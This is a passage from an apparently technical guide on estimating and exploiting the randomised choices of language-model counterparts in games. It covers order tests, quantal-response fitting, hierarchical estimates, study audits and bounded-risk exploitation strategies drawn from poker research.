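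Picking one reply's totals at random would not restore the missing variation either. At a stated probability of 15%, ten independent answers include exactly one 1 about 35% of the time, and three or more about 18% of the time. Across 1,000 replies, most of the models Yang and Zhang tested clustered heavily at exactly one 1. The exception was Qwen 3, which gave no 1s in almost 99% of replies, compared with the 20% expected from independent draws.

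### Reacting to the last result

Foster showed models their past choices only in a task without an opponent. In a game, a model may also respond to whether it won. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play rock-paper-scissors for 50 rounds at temperature 1, against each other and against copies of themselves. After each round, the prompt reported both choices and both payoffs. The payoffs were slightly uneven, so the equilibrium was to play Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter each.

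The models used the three actions about equally often, as people do, but in 63 of 126 model runs a chi-square test found that the next choice depended on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 human players. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six such results among the model runs. A modeller who looked only at how often each action was used would miss this dependence, and the play would look uniformly random.

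Zheng and colleagues classify each move by its relation to the player's previous one. A player can stay with the same action, upgrade to the action that beats it, or downgrade to the action that it beats. After a loss, many models downgraded more than 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. Downgrading after a loss means playing the action that would have won the last round. For example, a model that loses with Paper to Scissors downgrades to Rock, which beats Scissors.

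The habit hurts the models against an opponent that switches moves after winning. One of the study's bots usually repeats its move after a loss and downgrades after a win, switching to the move it just beat. When its Scissors beats the model's Paper, the model switches to Rock and the bot to Paper, so the bot wins again. The bot then plays Rock against the model's Scissors, and the cycle continues. Over 50 rounds, the models won on average 6.4 fewer rounds than this bot, and DeepSeek-R1 won 20.3 fewer. Human players won 6.4 more rounds than the bot. The same habit helps against a bot that usually repeats its move after a win, and the models won 4.5 more rounds than that bot.

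Basing the next move on the last result works well against an opponent that repeats winning moves, and a model playing another model may have had some reason to expect that. But the models hardly changed their response to a loss when the opponent's rule changed, which suggests they were not adapting to the opponent. These are older models, and the study doesn't establish how often current ones behave this way. The 63 runs without a significant result don't prove independent play, because dividing 50 rounds among three outcomes and three responses leaves few cases in each cell.

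### Testing a log for order

The modeller can look for these patterns with very little machinery. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same action, so Top-Top-Bottom-Top has three runs. If a log contains a Tops and b Bottoms and every order is equally likely, the expected number of runs is

1 + 2ab / (a + b)

This test takes the totals as given, so it checks exchangeability without requiring the modeller to know the rate.

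A log of 20 choices with 14 Tops (70%) and 6 Bottoms has an expected 9.4 runs if the order is random, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If all the Tops come first, there are only two runs, which is extremely unlikely by chance. This could mean that the model version changed partway through the log, or that the log joins two episodes with different settled choices. A log that repeats Top-Top-Bottom six times and ends with two Tops has 13 runs, the most possible with 6 Bottoms. About 4% of random orders have that many.

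A 4% result might not alarm anyone, although this counterpart is completely predictable. A transition table shows the pattern better. It has a row for each recent history and counts what came next:

| Last two choices | Next was Top | Next was Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Top | 0 | 6 |
| Top, Bottom | 6 | 0 |
| Bottom, Top | 6 | 0 |

If the draws were independent, each row would show about 70% Top. When the cell counts are too small for a chi-square test, the modeller can shuffle the log several thousand times and see how often the shuffled rows differ from each other as much as the real ones do. In a game, the rows should also include the previous result and the modeller's own last move, because a counterpart can react to either even if it doesn't tend to repeat or alternate its own choices.

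Quotas call for a comparison between episodes, since a run count or a table of recent choices can miss them. Ten fair draws contain five Tops on average with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the totals of many ten-round episodes should vary by roughly that much. The main patterns look like this:

| What the counterpart does | Runs within an episode | Transition table | Totals across episodes |
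|---|---|---|---|
| Draws independently at one rate | About as expected | Rows agree | Normal spread |
| Draws once and repeats | One | Always the same action again | All or nothing |
| Draws at a new rate each episode | About as expected | Rows agree within an episode, but pooled rows favour repeats | Too much spread |
| Alternates | Too many | Usually the other action next | Too little spread |
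| Fills a quota | Often near normal | Depends on the total so far and the rounds left | Almost no spread |
| Reacts to the last result | Can look normal | Rows differ by win, loss and tie | Can look normal |

The modeller should count runs and transitions within each episode before pooling the counts. If a counterpart always plays Top in ten episodes and always plays Bottom in ten others, pooling all twenty into one table makes it look as if the counterpart deliberately repeats its choices, when each episode may have had a different prompt.

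The amount of data needed depends on the pattern. A fair coin alternates perfectly through ten choices only once in 512 attempts, so a single episode can expose a strict alternator. If a counterpart switches 60% of the time, the modeller needs about 100 consecutive pairs of choices before the difference from 50% reaches two standard errors. Including more history in each row leaves fewer cases per row.

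If a test finds that choices depend on the last round, the modeller can replace the single rate with a separate rate for each possible outcome of that round. Zhu and Lin prove that, against a counterpart that looks back a fixed number of rounds, some strategy that maximises long-run payoff looks back no further and needs no randomness. A quota over ten decisions is harder to model because the modeller has to track the running total and the number of decisions left.

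## Estimating the probabilities from observed choices

The forecasts so far started from a rate, or a spread of possible rates, that the modeller already had. The modeller has to get these from the game's payoffs, the counterpart's past choices, or both.

The modeller can calculate the equilibrium mix from the payoff table alone. A *quantal response* model also uses the payoffs, but it assumes that the counterpart chooses actions with higher payoffs more often without always choosing the best one. The modeller fits the strength of that tendency to observed choices. A simpler method ignores the payoffs and counts how often each language model takes each action. A *hierarchical model* estimates a rate for each prompt variant and how much the rates vary across variants.

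| Form | Data it needs | Assumed source of randomness | When it carries over to a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | Both players' payoffs, no choices | A draw at odds that leave the modeller indifferent | When the counterpart really plays equilibrium |
| Logit quantal response | Payoffs, the counterpart's belief about the modeller, and choices, ideally from several games | Noise in comparing expected payoffs | When payoff scale, temperature and the way the counterpart forms beliefs stay the same |
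| Plain frequency | Choices in this game, from the same traffic | Any source, summed into one rate | Only when the counterpart's habit doesn't depend on the payoffs |
| Hierarchical model | Several replies to each of many variants | A fresh draw for each reply, at a rate that depends on the prompt | To new wordings of the same game, but not to new payoffs unless the modeller builds them in |

The equilibrium mix is a poor default estimate, since Foster's reasoning models departed from it in both roles whenever k was above 2. It also gives the modeller no reason to prefer Left or Right, because both then have the same expected payoff.

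### The logit formula

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual logit form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a given the player's belief about the others, and the sum covers every available action b. The *precision parameter* λ is zero or positive. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. With two actions, only the difference in expected payoff matters:

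P(Top) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(Top) − U(Bottom))))

In the running example, a Row player who thinks Left and Right are equally likely expects Top to earn k/2 − 1 more base prizes than Bottom. At k = 4 the difference is one base prize, so if the player chooses Top 70% of the time, λ = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 per base prize.

That calculation fixed Row's belief at 50–50, but in a quantal response equilibrium each player's belief must match the other's actual odds. If Row plays Top more often, Column plays Left less often, which reduces Top's advantage. With one λ for both players, Top's equilibrium probability never exceeds 68% at k = 4 or about 85% at k = 8, whatever the value of λ. Five of Foster's six reasoning models exceeded both limits, so the equilibrium version can't fit them. A fixed 50–50 belief can fit them; for example, a λ of about 6 gives Gemma 4's 99.8% at k = 4.

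The fixed belief predicts less accurately when the modeller applies it to another game or role. Gemini chose Top 63.9% of the time at k = 4, which implies λ of about 0.57. That value predicts 85% Top at k = 8, but Gemini chose Top 98.9% of the time. For Column, a 50–50 belief makes Left and Right equally good at every k, so the formula predicts 50% Left. Five of the six models chose Left between 0% and 34% of the time at k = 4. The sixth, Nemotron, chose Left 47% of the time, but this is weak support for the formula because Nemotron almost always chose whichever action its prompt listed first.

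The beliefs about the other player that Gemini stated in its written reasoning may explain this. As Row, it usually expected Column to play Left often enough to favour Top, but in all ten Column replies that Foster read, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize. The modeller therefore has to estimate a belief for each role as well as λ. Choices from a single two-action game aren't enough to separate a belief from λ, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of λ and the expected lead.

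### Why λ depends on payoff scale and temperature

Since λ multiplies a payoff, its units are the inverse of the payoff's. With a base prize of $10, a λ of 0.85 per base prize is 0.085 per dollar. If the modeller applies 0.085 per dollar to the same game with a $100 base prize, Top's lead becomes $100 and the forecast rises from 70% to 99.98%. In Foster's experiment, multiplying every prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points, so a λ expressed per base prize would have predicted choices at the larger prizes far better than one expressed per dollar.

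A harder problem is that the choices alone don't separate a model's sensitivity to payoffs from its sampling temperature. Suppose the score of each action's token equals β times its expected payoff. The sampler divides scores by the temperature T, so the odds of Top to Bottom are exp(β × lead / T), where lead is Top's expected payoff minus Bottom's. The λ that the modeller fits is therefore β/T. A language model with β = 1 at temperature 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 2 at temperature 2, so collecting more choices doesn't help. The modeller would need the token scores, or choices at several known temperatures from a model that answers immediately. When a model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so the odds of the final action may not follow this formula.

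*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) treats temperature as the natural counterpart of λ because both formulas are softmax functions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which two models correspond only if translating one into the other preserves the value of every combination of strategies. Token scores don't automatically meet that standard, because they need not be proportional to payoffs.

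### The audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked and corrected their earlier study of 1,855 interactions among seven language models. Their main test of quantal response uses a bluffing game. In each round, both players receive a private number from 1 to 6, claim that number or a higher one, and state which of the opponent's possible claims they would challenge. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. Catching a bluff transfers 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, while a false accusation transfers 2 points from the challenger to the other player.

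In the equilibrium they computed, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. Across the numbers 1 to 3, that is a bluff rate of two thirds. They fitted each candidate on 70% of the games and scored it on the other 30%, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Scores closer to zero are better, and a coin toss scores −0.693. These are the five models with usable replies:

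| Model | Bluff rate, numbers 1 to 3 | Score: model's own fitted rate | Score: constant two thirds | Score: logit quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |

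A single rate fitted to each model predicted held-out choices as well as or better than every equilibrium and quantal-response candidate. The constant rate of two thirds did about as well only for models whose own rate was close to it, and the logit formula predicted barely better than a coin toss. The equilibrium's separate rates for each private number predicted poorly for all five models. Claude Haiku bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, whereas the equilibrium prescribes always bluffing on 1s and 2s and never on 3s. Because Haiku's rate varied with the private number, fitting a separate rate for each number would probably predict better than the single rate.

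The logit result doesn't rule out a quantal response to the game's real payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's fits still use utilities that give players the number they claim plus a bonus for bluffing, although the game itself did not score players this way. The fits also use a fixed rule to set players' beliefs about being challenged. The test therefore rejects the formula only in combination with those utilities and beliefs. Simulations recovered a positive λ accurately from as few as 18 games, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

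The fitted values are also a poor measure of how random or strategic a model is. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted the full range of claims, GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ, at 1.11, although it bluffed least. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, λ was zero for all six models with usable data. A λ of zero ordinarily means that a model chooses each action with equal probability, but the models cooperated in about nine out of ten valid replies. The estimate was zero because the actions the models took did not, on average, have higher utility than the alternative.

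The correction was needed because some reasoning models used up the 1,024-token limit on each reply before answering. The parser then silently filled in a fixed action. In the bluffing game, it entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 in place of 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it recorded empty replies as defection, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves and made the model look like a shrewd defector among cooperative opponents. In an auction, it entered the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer seemed to bid perfectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if they can recover the recorded action from the raw reply, and any modeller with saved replies can do the same check.

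Even a valid frequency estimate applies only to the prompt wording used to measure it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced a game's story-like rules with a formal description and ran ten self-play games per version. GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. The rewording also dropped the word "bluff" and displayed the legal range of claims each round, so the cause of the rise is unclear.

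### Where quantal response fits well

Ferraz and colleagues found that a logit response to a fixed 50–50 belief describes play in their 144 games. Three of their four models favoured the action with the higher expected payoff under that belief, and chose at chance when the two payoffs were equal. These models were about twice as sensitive to the payoff difference as human players. Because the difference varied from game to game, the formula could capture variation in play that a single choice rate would miss. Equilibrium requires mixing in only 18 of the games. Ferraz and colleagues also averaged each game over four counterbalanced prompt forms, which removes much of the presentation effect that a modeller using a single prompt would face.

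Huang and colleagues report that a logistic function closely fits a model's choices in a task where the model infers a hidden fact from a noisy signal. The task has no opponent, and the signal's odds determine the expected payoffs, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the model's beliefs.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a more flexible version to 22 models in 13 games, with 30 runs per game at temperature 1. This version has two parameters, an average depth of reasoning about the opponent and a scale that links depth to λ. They fitted both separately for each game, and the depths varied widely. GPT-o1's estimated depth was 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.14 in a mixed-motive game; DeepSeek-R1's was 0.08 in the same competitive game and 4.23 in a cooperative one. A modeller could hardly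 use the depth from one game to forecast play in another. In a two-action game, a player's 30 choices also give only one number, the share of choices that went to one action, which isn't enough to estimate two parameters. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that Jia and colleagues neither compared their fits with a plain fitted rate nor screened out invalid replies, so some apparent differences in reasoning may be differences in habit or errors in data collection.

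Quantal response is therefore most useful before the modeller has observed any choices in the new game, since there are no frequencies to calculate yet. Once the modeller has valid replies, they should soon carry more weight in the estimate than the quantal response prediction.

### A rate for each prompt variant

A hierarchical model settles how much weight to give a few replies to one variant. Let m be the average probability of Top across variants, and let ρ be the share of the variance that lies between variants. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, then after s Tops in n replies to one variant the forecast is

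(s + cm) / (n + c), where c = 1/ρ − 1

The average acts like c extra replies. Setting m = 1/2 and c = 2 gives the earlier forecast for an unknown rate, (s + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose the average probability of Top is 70% and a variant has produced 2 Tops in 5 replies. If ρ is 0.56, c is about 0.8 and the forecast for that variant is 44%, so a modeller playing Column should choose Left. If ρ is 0.02, c is 49 and the forecast is 67%, so the modeller should choose Right. The actions differ because in the second case the variant's shortfall from the average is probably sampling noise.

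For a variant with no replies yet, the forecast is m in both cases. The modeller can improve it by letting m vary with visible features, such as listing order, or by using a payoff-based forecast as the starting value in a new game.

### What 480 replies are worth

The same ρ determines how precisely the modeller knows the pooled share. Suppose a log holds 480 replies, 40 to each of 12 prompts drawn at random from the counterpart's traffic, and Top's share is 70%. If all 480 replies were independent, the standard error would be √(0.21/480), or 2.1 percentage points. But replies to the same prompt resemble each other, which multiplies the variance of the average by a factor called the *design effect*. For n replies per prompt, this factor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

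In Qwen3.8's immediate answers as Row at k = 2, differences between prompts accounted for about 56% of the variance. The design effect is therefore 1 + 39 × 0.56, or 22.8, so the 480 replies carry as much information as 21 independent ones. This raises the standard error to 10 percentage points and gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 90%. The modeller can barely rule out a probability of 50%, at which Left and Right have equal payoffs.

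More replies to the same prompts hardly help, but more prompts do:

| Prompts | Replies to each | Equivalent independent replies | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 21 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 400 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 48 | 10 | 79 | 5.1 |
| 240 | 2 | 308 | 2.6 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 2.1 |

Two replies to each of 240 prompts is a good compromise, because one reply per prompt gives no way to estimate ρ.

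The correction applies when the counterpart may receive a new prompt in the next case. If it will receive only these 12 prompts, in equal proportions, only the variation within prompts matters, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Foster's 12 prompts are a balanced set, not a random sample, so the example takes only Qwen3.8's value of ρ from Foster.

### Testing on held-out prompts

To test whether a fitted model can predict choices on new prompts, the modeller has to hold out whole prompts. A random split of the replies puts some from every prompt in both the training and test sets, so a table of each prompt's past choice rates scores well even if it cannot predict choices for a new wording.

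Qwen3.8's immediate answers as Row, at a base prize of $100, are an example. At k = 2, each prompt appears in the records under two labellings. Both records must go on the same side of the split, and holding out a whole pair of letters ensures this. In the J/F and K/Q prompts, Qwen3.8 chose Top 85% of the time when Top was listed first and 12% when it was listed second. In the held-out W/Z prompts, the shares were 87.5% and 11%. On the audit's scale, a forecast based on listing order scores −0.37 on the held-out prompts, while one based on the pooled share scores −0.69, no better than a 50/50 forecast.

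The same rule fails in a new game. At k = 4, Qwen3.8 chose Top 66% of the time when Top came first and 68% when Top came second. The rule from k = 2 would score about −1.13 in this game, much worse than a coin toss. A modeller who wants to forecast choices under new payoffs therefore has to hold out whole games as well as prompts, and one who expects a new model version has to test on a version left out of the fit.

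### Errors and their direction

Many common mistakes push the estimate in a predictable direction:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Recording empty or truncated replies as a fixed action | The share moves towards that action |
| Averaging over both listing orders when the case at hand has only one | The forecast is too close to 50% if order matters |
| Treating replies to one prompt as independent | The standard error is too small, by a factor of 4.8 in the 12-prompt example |
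| Splitting replies instead of prompts for testing | Accuracy on new prompts looks too high |
| Fitting one λ to prompts with different odds | λ is usually too low, and forecasts for larger payoff leads too close to 50% |
| Applying a λ per dollar to a game with larger prizes | The forecast is too extreme if the counterpart responds to relative payoffs |
| Sampling immediate answers below the counterpart's temperature | The forecast is usually too extreme |
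| Allowing only values of λ at or above zero | The average estimate is too high when the true value is zero |
| Assuming equilibrium when a reasoning Row player has a large prize for Top | The probability of Top is too low |

Two errors can also make an observed rate appear to match the equilibrium. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study reported that bluffing settled near an equilibrium rate of 34%. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 34%, but the parser's fixed claims, which were never bluffs, had lowered it from 52% among valid replies. The equilibrium rate was also wrong, because the first version had derived it from payoffs that the game did not use. The correct equilibrium rate was 67%.

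## Choosing a response and limiting the loss if the estimate is wrong

Once the modeller has estimated p, the probability that Row plays Top, it can compare Column's expected payoffs. These are (2 − p)u for Left and (1 + p)u for Right, where u is the base prize, so Right is better when p is above one half. At p = 0.96, which is about how often both students and reasoning models played Top at k = 8, Column earns an average of 1.96u by playing Right, compared with 1.5u in equilibrium.

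The estimate only needs to be on the correct side of one half. A modeller who believes p is 0.7 and one who believes it is 0.96 both play Right. Even if the estimate is on the wrong side, the loss is small when the true value is close to one half. If p is really 0.52, playing Left instead of Right gives up 0.04u. The loss is large if the modeller plays Right against a counterpart that almost always plays Bottom, which could happen if the log came from a different prompt or model version.

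### What a cue is worth

Suppose p is 0.5 in the pooled log, but half the prompts always lead to Top and the other half never do. A modeller who can't see the prompt earns 1.5u on average from either action, while one who can see it picks the right action every time and earns 2u. The extra 0.5u comes from seeing the prompt, and collecting more data on the pooled share wouldn't provide it.

More generally, the better action earns (1.5 + |p − 1/2|)u. A modeller who sees the prompt benefits from how far p is from one half for that prompt, while one who doesn't see it benefits only from how far the average p is from one half. For example, when Qwen3.8 answered immediately as Row at k = 2 with a $100 base prize, its pooled share of Top was 48.8%. A Column player who knows only that share can expect to earn 1.51u. Also knowing whether Top came first in the prompt raises this to about 1.87u.

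The modeller may not need to see the counterpart's prompt. Foster changed the listing order for both players together, so a Column player in that design could infer Row's order from its own prompt. An application that fills in both prompts from one template could reveal the same information.

### A hedge in the running game

Column can protect itself completely by playing Left and Right with equal probability:

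½(2 − p)u + ½(1 + p)u = 1.5u

The p cancels, so the even mix earns Column 1.5u on average whatever Row does. No strategy guarantees Column a higher average, because Row can limit Column to 1.5u by tossing a fair coin to choose its move.

When k is above 2, this isn't Column's equilibrium mix. In equilibrium Column plays Left with probability 1/k, which earns

(1 + 1/k + (1 − 2/k)p)u

At k = 2 this is 1.5u for every p. At k = 4 it is (1.25 + 0.5p)u, which falls to 1.25u if Row always plays Bottom. At k = 8 the worst case is 1.125u. The equilibrium odds keep Row indifferent but don't protect Column from these worst cases.

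To exploit the estimate without relying on it fully, the modeller can put weight w on Right and the remaining 1 − w on the even mix. The expected payoff is then

w(1 + p)u + (1 − w)1.5u = (1.5 + w(p − 0.5))u

Compared with the even mix, the modeller gains 0.46wu if p is 0.96 and loses 0.5wu if p is 0. In units of u:

| Weight w | Probability of Right | Payoff if p = 0.96 | Payoff if p = 0.7 | Payoff if p = 0 |
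|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.96 | 1.70 | 1.00 |

The third row is also Column's equilibrium mix at k = 4, so a modeller who chooses that mix to be cautious is already putting half the weight on a bet that Row favours Top.

Suppose the modeller believes that p is 0.96 with probability c and that otherwise Row always plays Bottom. The expected gain from weight w is w(0.96c − 0.5)u, which is largest at w = 1 if c is above about 0.52 and at w = 0 if c is lower. Expected payoff alone therefore never favours a weight in between. A partial weight makes sense when the modeller has a limit on the loss it can accept or can't estimate c credibly. With a limit of 0.1u, w is 0.2 and the expected gain at p = 0.96 is 0.092u. A modeller that is itself a language model should take the 60/40 draw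 from a randomiser, for the same reasons that apply to the counterpart.

### Safe exploitation in larger games

Researchers who build poker programs have studied this trade-off for two decades. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) defines exploitation as the most a player can win from a specific opponent, and exploitability as the most it risks losing by playing that way. In 2004 McCracken and Bowling proposed choosing the most profitable strategy among those that lose no more than a fixed amount ε in the worst case. In the running game, this rule gives the hedge above with w = 2ε/u, but the calculation was impractical for larger games.

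Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced a more practical method, the restricted Nash response, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes it, the player assumes that the opponent follows a fixed model with probability r and otherwise plays rationally, knowing what the player believes. The player then solves for an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when r = 0 and a full best response to the model when r = 1.

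In the running game at k = 2, with a model that plays Top 96% of the time, the solution is for Column to play the even mix when r is below about 0.52 and always play Right when r is above it. At the threshold, every hedge in the table is a solution. If k is above 2, the method protects Column less. Below the threshold it returns Column's equilibrium mix, because a rational Row pursues its own prize rather than trying to hurt Column. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) deals with games like this, where one player's gain isn't the other's loss, by allowing for an opponent that sometimes plays whatever is worst for the player.

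Safe exploitation is a stricter standard. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes it as profiting from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. Column can guarantee that value, 1.5u, only by playing the even mix, which earns exactly 1.5u against every opponent. Column therefore cannot exploit an opponent's errors without risking a payoff below 1.5u.

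In the running game, halving the weight halves both the gain and the risk. Poker offers a better trade-off because it has many decision points, and a player can adjust some of them with little added risk. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) computed restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Against an opponent that called too often, the response at r = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain available to a full best response, with 6% of the full response's exploitability.

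Li and Huang's program starts from equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. It treats an action's frequency as exploitable only when the confidence interval for that frequency lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. The interval is built to stay valid however often the program checks it. The program then models the opponent using the edge of the interval closest to equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It solves for a restricted response, calculates the most that any opponent could win against that complete strategy, and plays it only if that amount is within a preset budget. An error in the opponent model can reduce the winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget, because the check doesn't use the model.

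The team also tested a simple mixture, like the hedge above, which played a full best response half the time and equilibrium the other half. It won slightly more per hand than the budgeted program, 0.227 chips against 0.209. But a worst-case opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from it, more than 13 times the budget of 0.15. A full best response to an opponent that is close to equilibrium can be very easy to exploit, and mixing reduces that weakness only in proportion to how often the best response is played. The simple hedge is safe to use in matching pennies because the modeller can work out its worst case, 0.5wu, from the payoff table.

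The modeller can be similarly cautious by judging a response at the interval's lower edge. For the earlier log of 480 replies, 70% of them Top, that edge is about 66% if the replies are treated as independent, and Right still gains 0.16u there. Allowing for differences between the 12 prompts lowers the edge to about 50%, where Right gains nothing, so a cautious modeller would stay with the even mix.

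This caution makes the program slow to exploit weak opponents. Twelve of Li and Huang's opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision, and the program had begun to exploit one of them after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfectly informed player, but the program won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered arose too rarely. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead trains a poker player to exploit weak opponents. It reports large gains against flawed hand-written policies and competitive results against equilibrium play. Such results are weaker protection than a calculated limit on the loss against any opponent, because they cover only the opponents tested.

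### How much an opponent can gain from current models

Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning how each model tends to play. For every prompt, Foster split the replies at random into two halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best action and calculated that action's average payoff against the other half. Because the halves are separate, an opponent that fits only noise in the first gains nothing on average in the second. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all payoff settings.

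| Model | No randomiser | Randomiser available | 95% interval with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 56.2% | 13.7% | 10.1% to 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% to 13.3% |
| Gemini | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% to 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | −1.9% to 9.3% |
| Haiku | 25.8% | −1.5% | −7.3% to 4.3% |

Even with a randomiser available, an opponent gains about 4% to 14% against four of the six models. For Luna and Haiku the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that they are safe, because the opponent had only five of the ten replies per prompt to learn from. Foster's bounds don't rule out gains of up to 18.5% against Luna and 14.3% against Haiku by an opponent that knew the exact odds.

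The averages don't show the large differences between roles. Column can earn at most 2u, a third above its equilibrium payoff, but Row's large prize lets it gain much more from small errors by Column. At k = 8 with the tool, Nemotron chose Left 30.6% of the time as Column. A Row player who always chose Top against it would earn (1 + 7 × 0.306)u, or about 3.14u, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium. By a rough calculation from the pooled shares, this case accounts for most of Nemotron's 13.7%.

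These opponents choose the action separately for each prompt, so they have the cue discussed above. A modeller who can't tell the prompts apart would often gain less.

### Equilibrium frequencies can hide a predictable order

A counterpart can lose badly while its action frequencies match equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play ordinary matching pennies and three other games for 50 rounds, with the history in the prompt. They measured Nash distance, the gap between both players' action frequencies and the nearest equilibrium, where 0 is an exact match.

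At temperature zero, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each playing a copy of itself, alternated between heads and tails, with both players choosing the same face every round. Both players used each face half the time, so the Nash distance was 0, yet player A won all 50 rounds. Player B never broke the pattern, even though its prompt gave the correct payoffs, which reward a mismatch. Some deterministic pattern was inevitable at temperature zero, but at 0.7, pairs of the larger models still had Nash distances of 0.04 or less while player A led by as much as 64 points.

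If Row strictly alternates in the running game, a modeller who knows only the 50% share earns 1.5u a round, while one who notices the alternation earns 2u. So even when the shares in a log match equilibrium, the modeller should run the order tests described earlier before settling for the even mix.

### Counterparts that adapt

So far p has been a fixed number that the modeller may have estimated wrongly. If the counterpart learns from the encounters, the modeller's choices change p. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other side learns.

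Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested opponent shaping with two agents built on a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, and trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The naive learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode and treated its opponent as part of a fixed environment. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes. Its training therefore rewarded actions that increased its later rewards by influencing the naive learner's updates.

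In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, two naive learners averaged close to zero. Against a shaper, the naive learner averaged −0.99 and the shaper 0.99. The shaper won equally often on two heads and on two tails, so the naive learner was still playing each face about half the time. Giving an agent a summary of past play without the slower updates didn't produce this advantage. The study used only one small model and one-token moves, and its agents retrained repeatedly during play, which a fixed-weight counterpart doesn't do.

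A counterpart with fixed weights can still react to its input. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. When asked for an answer without reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. Paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects, each of them soon settled into mutual defection. A modeller who had seen only the cooperative games might conclude that a larger model cooperates with probability 1, and plan to defect and collect 5 points every round. If the counterpart defects from the second round on, the modeller earns 54 points over 50 rounds instead of the 150 available from mutual cooperation.

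*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that an opponent may also mislead the estimate by playing one way at first, then exploit the response this provokes. Li and Huang simulated such an opponent in Leduc hold'em. Their program lost 0.009 chips a hand with a budget and 1.25 without one.

A per-round limit still allows losses to add up over a long match. Li and Huang trace a remedy to Ganzfried and Sandholm's work of 2015, which gives the player an explicit allowance that depends on the history of the match. A simple version for the running game works like this:

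1. The modeller sets aside 0.5u for the whole match and begins with w = 0.5.
2. After each round, it adds 0.5wu to the balance if Row played Top and subtracts 0.5wu if Row played Bottom.
3. It chooses the next w so that the possible loss, 0.5wu, is at most half the balance, with w never above 1.

If Row keeps playing Top, the balance rises to 0.75u and then 1.125u, and the modeller puts full weight on Right from the third round. If Row then switches to Bottom, the modeller first loses its earlier gains, and w shrinks as the balance falls. The balance never reaches zero, so the modeller's expected total is never more than 0.5u below what the even mix would have earned, however long the match lasts and however Row plays. The entries in step 2 use expected payoffs given Row's action, so a lucky draw by the modeller doesn't count as evidence of a weak opponent.

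### When a reliable forecast helps both players

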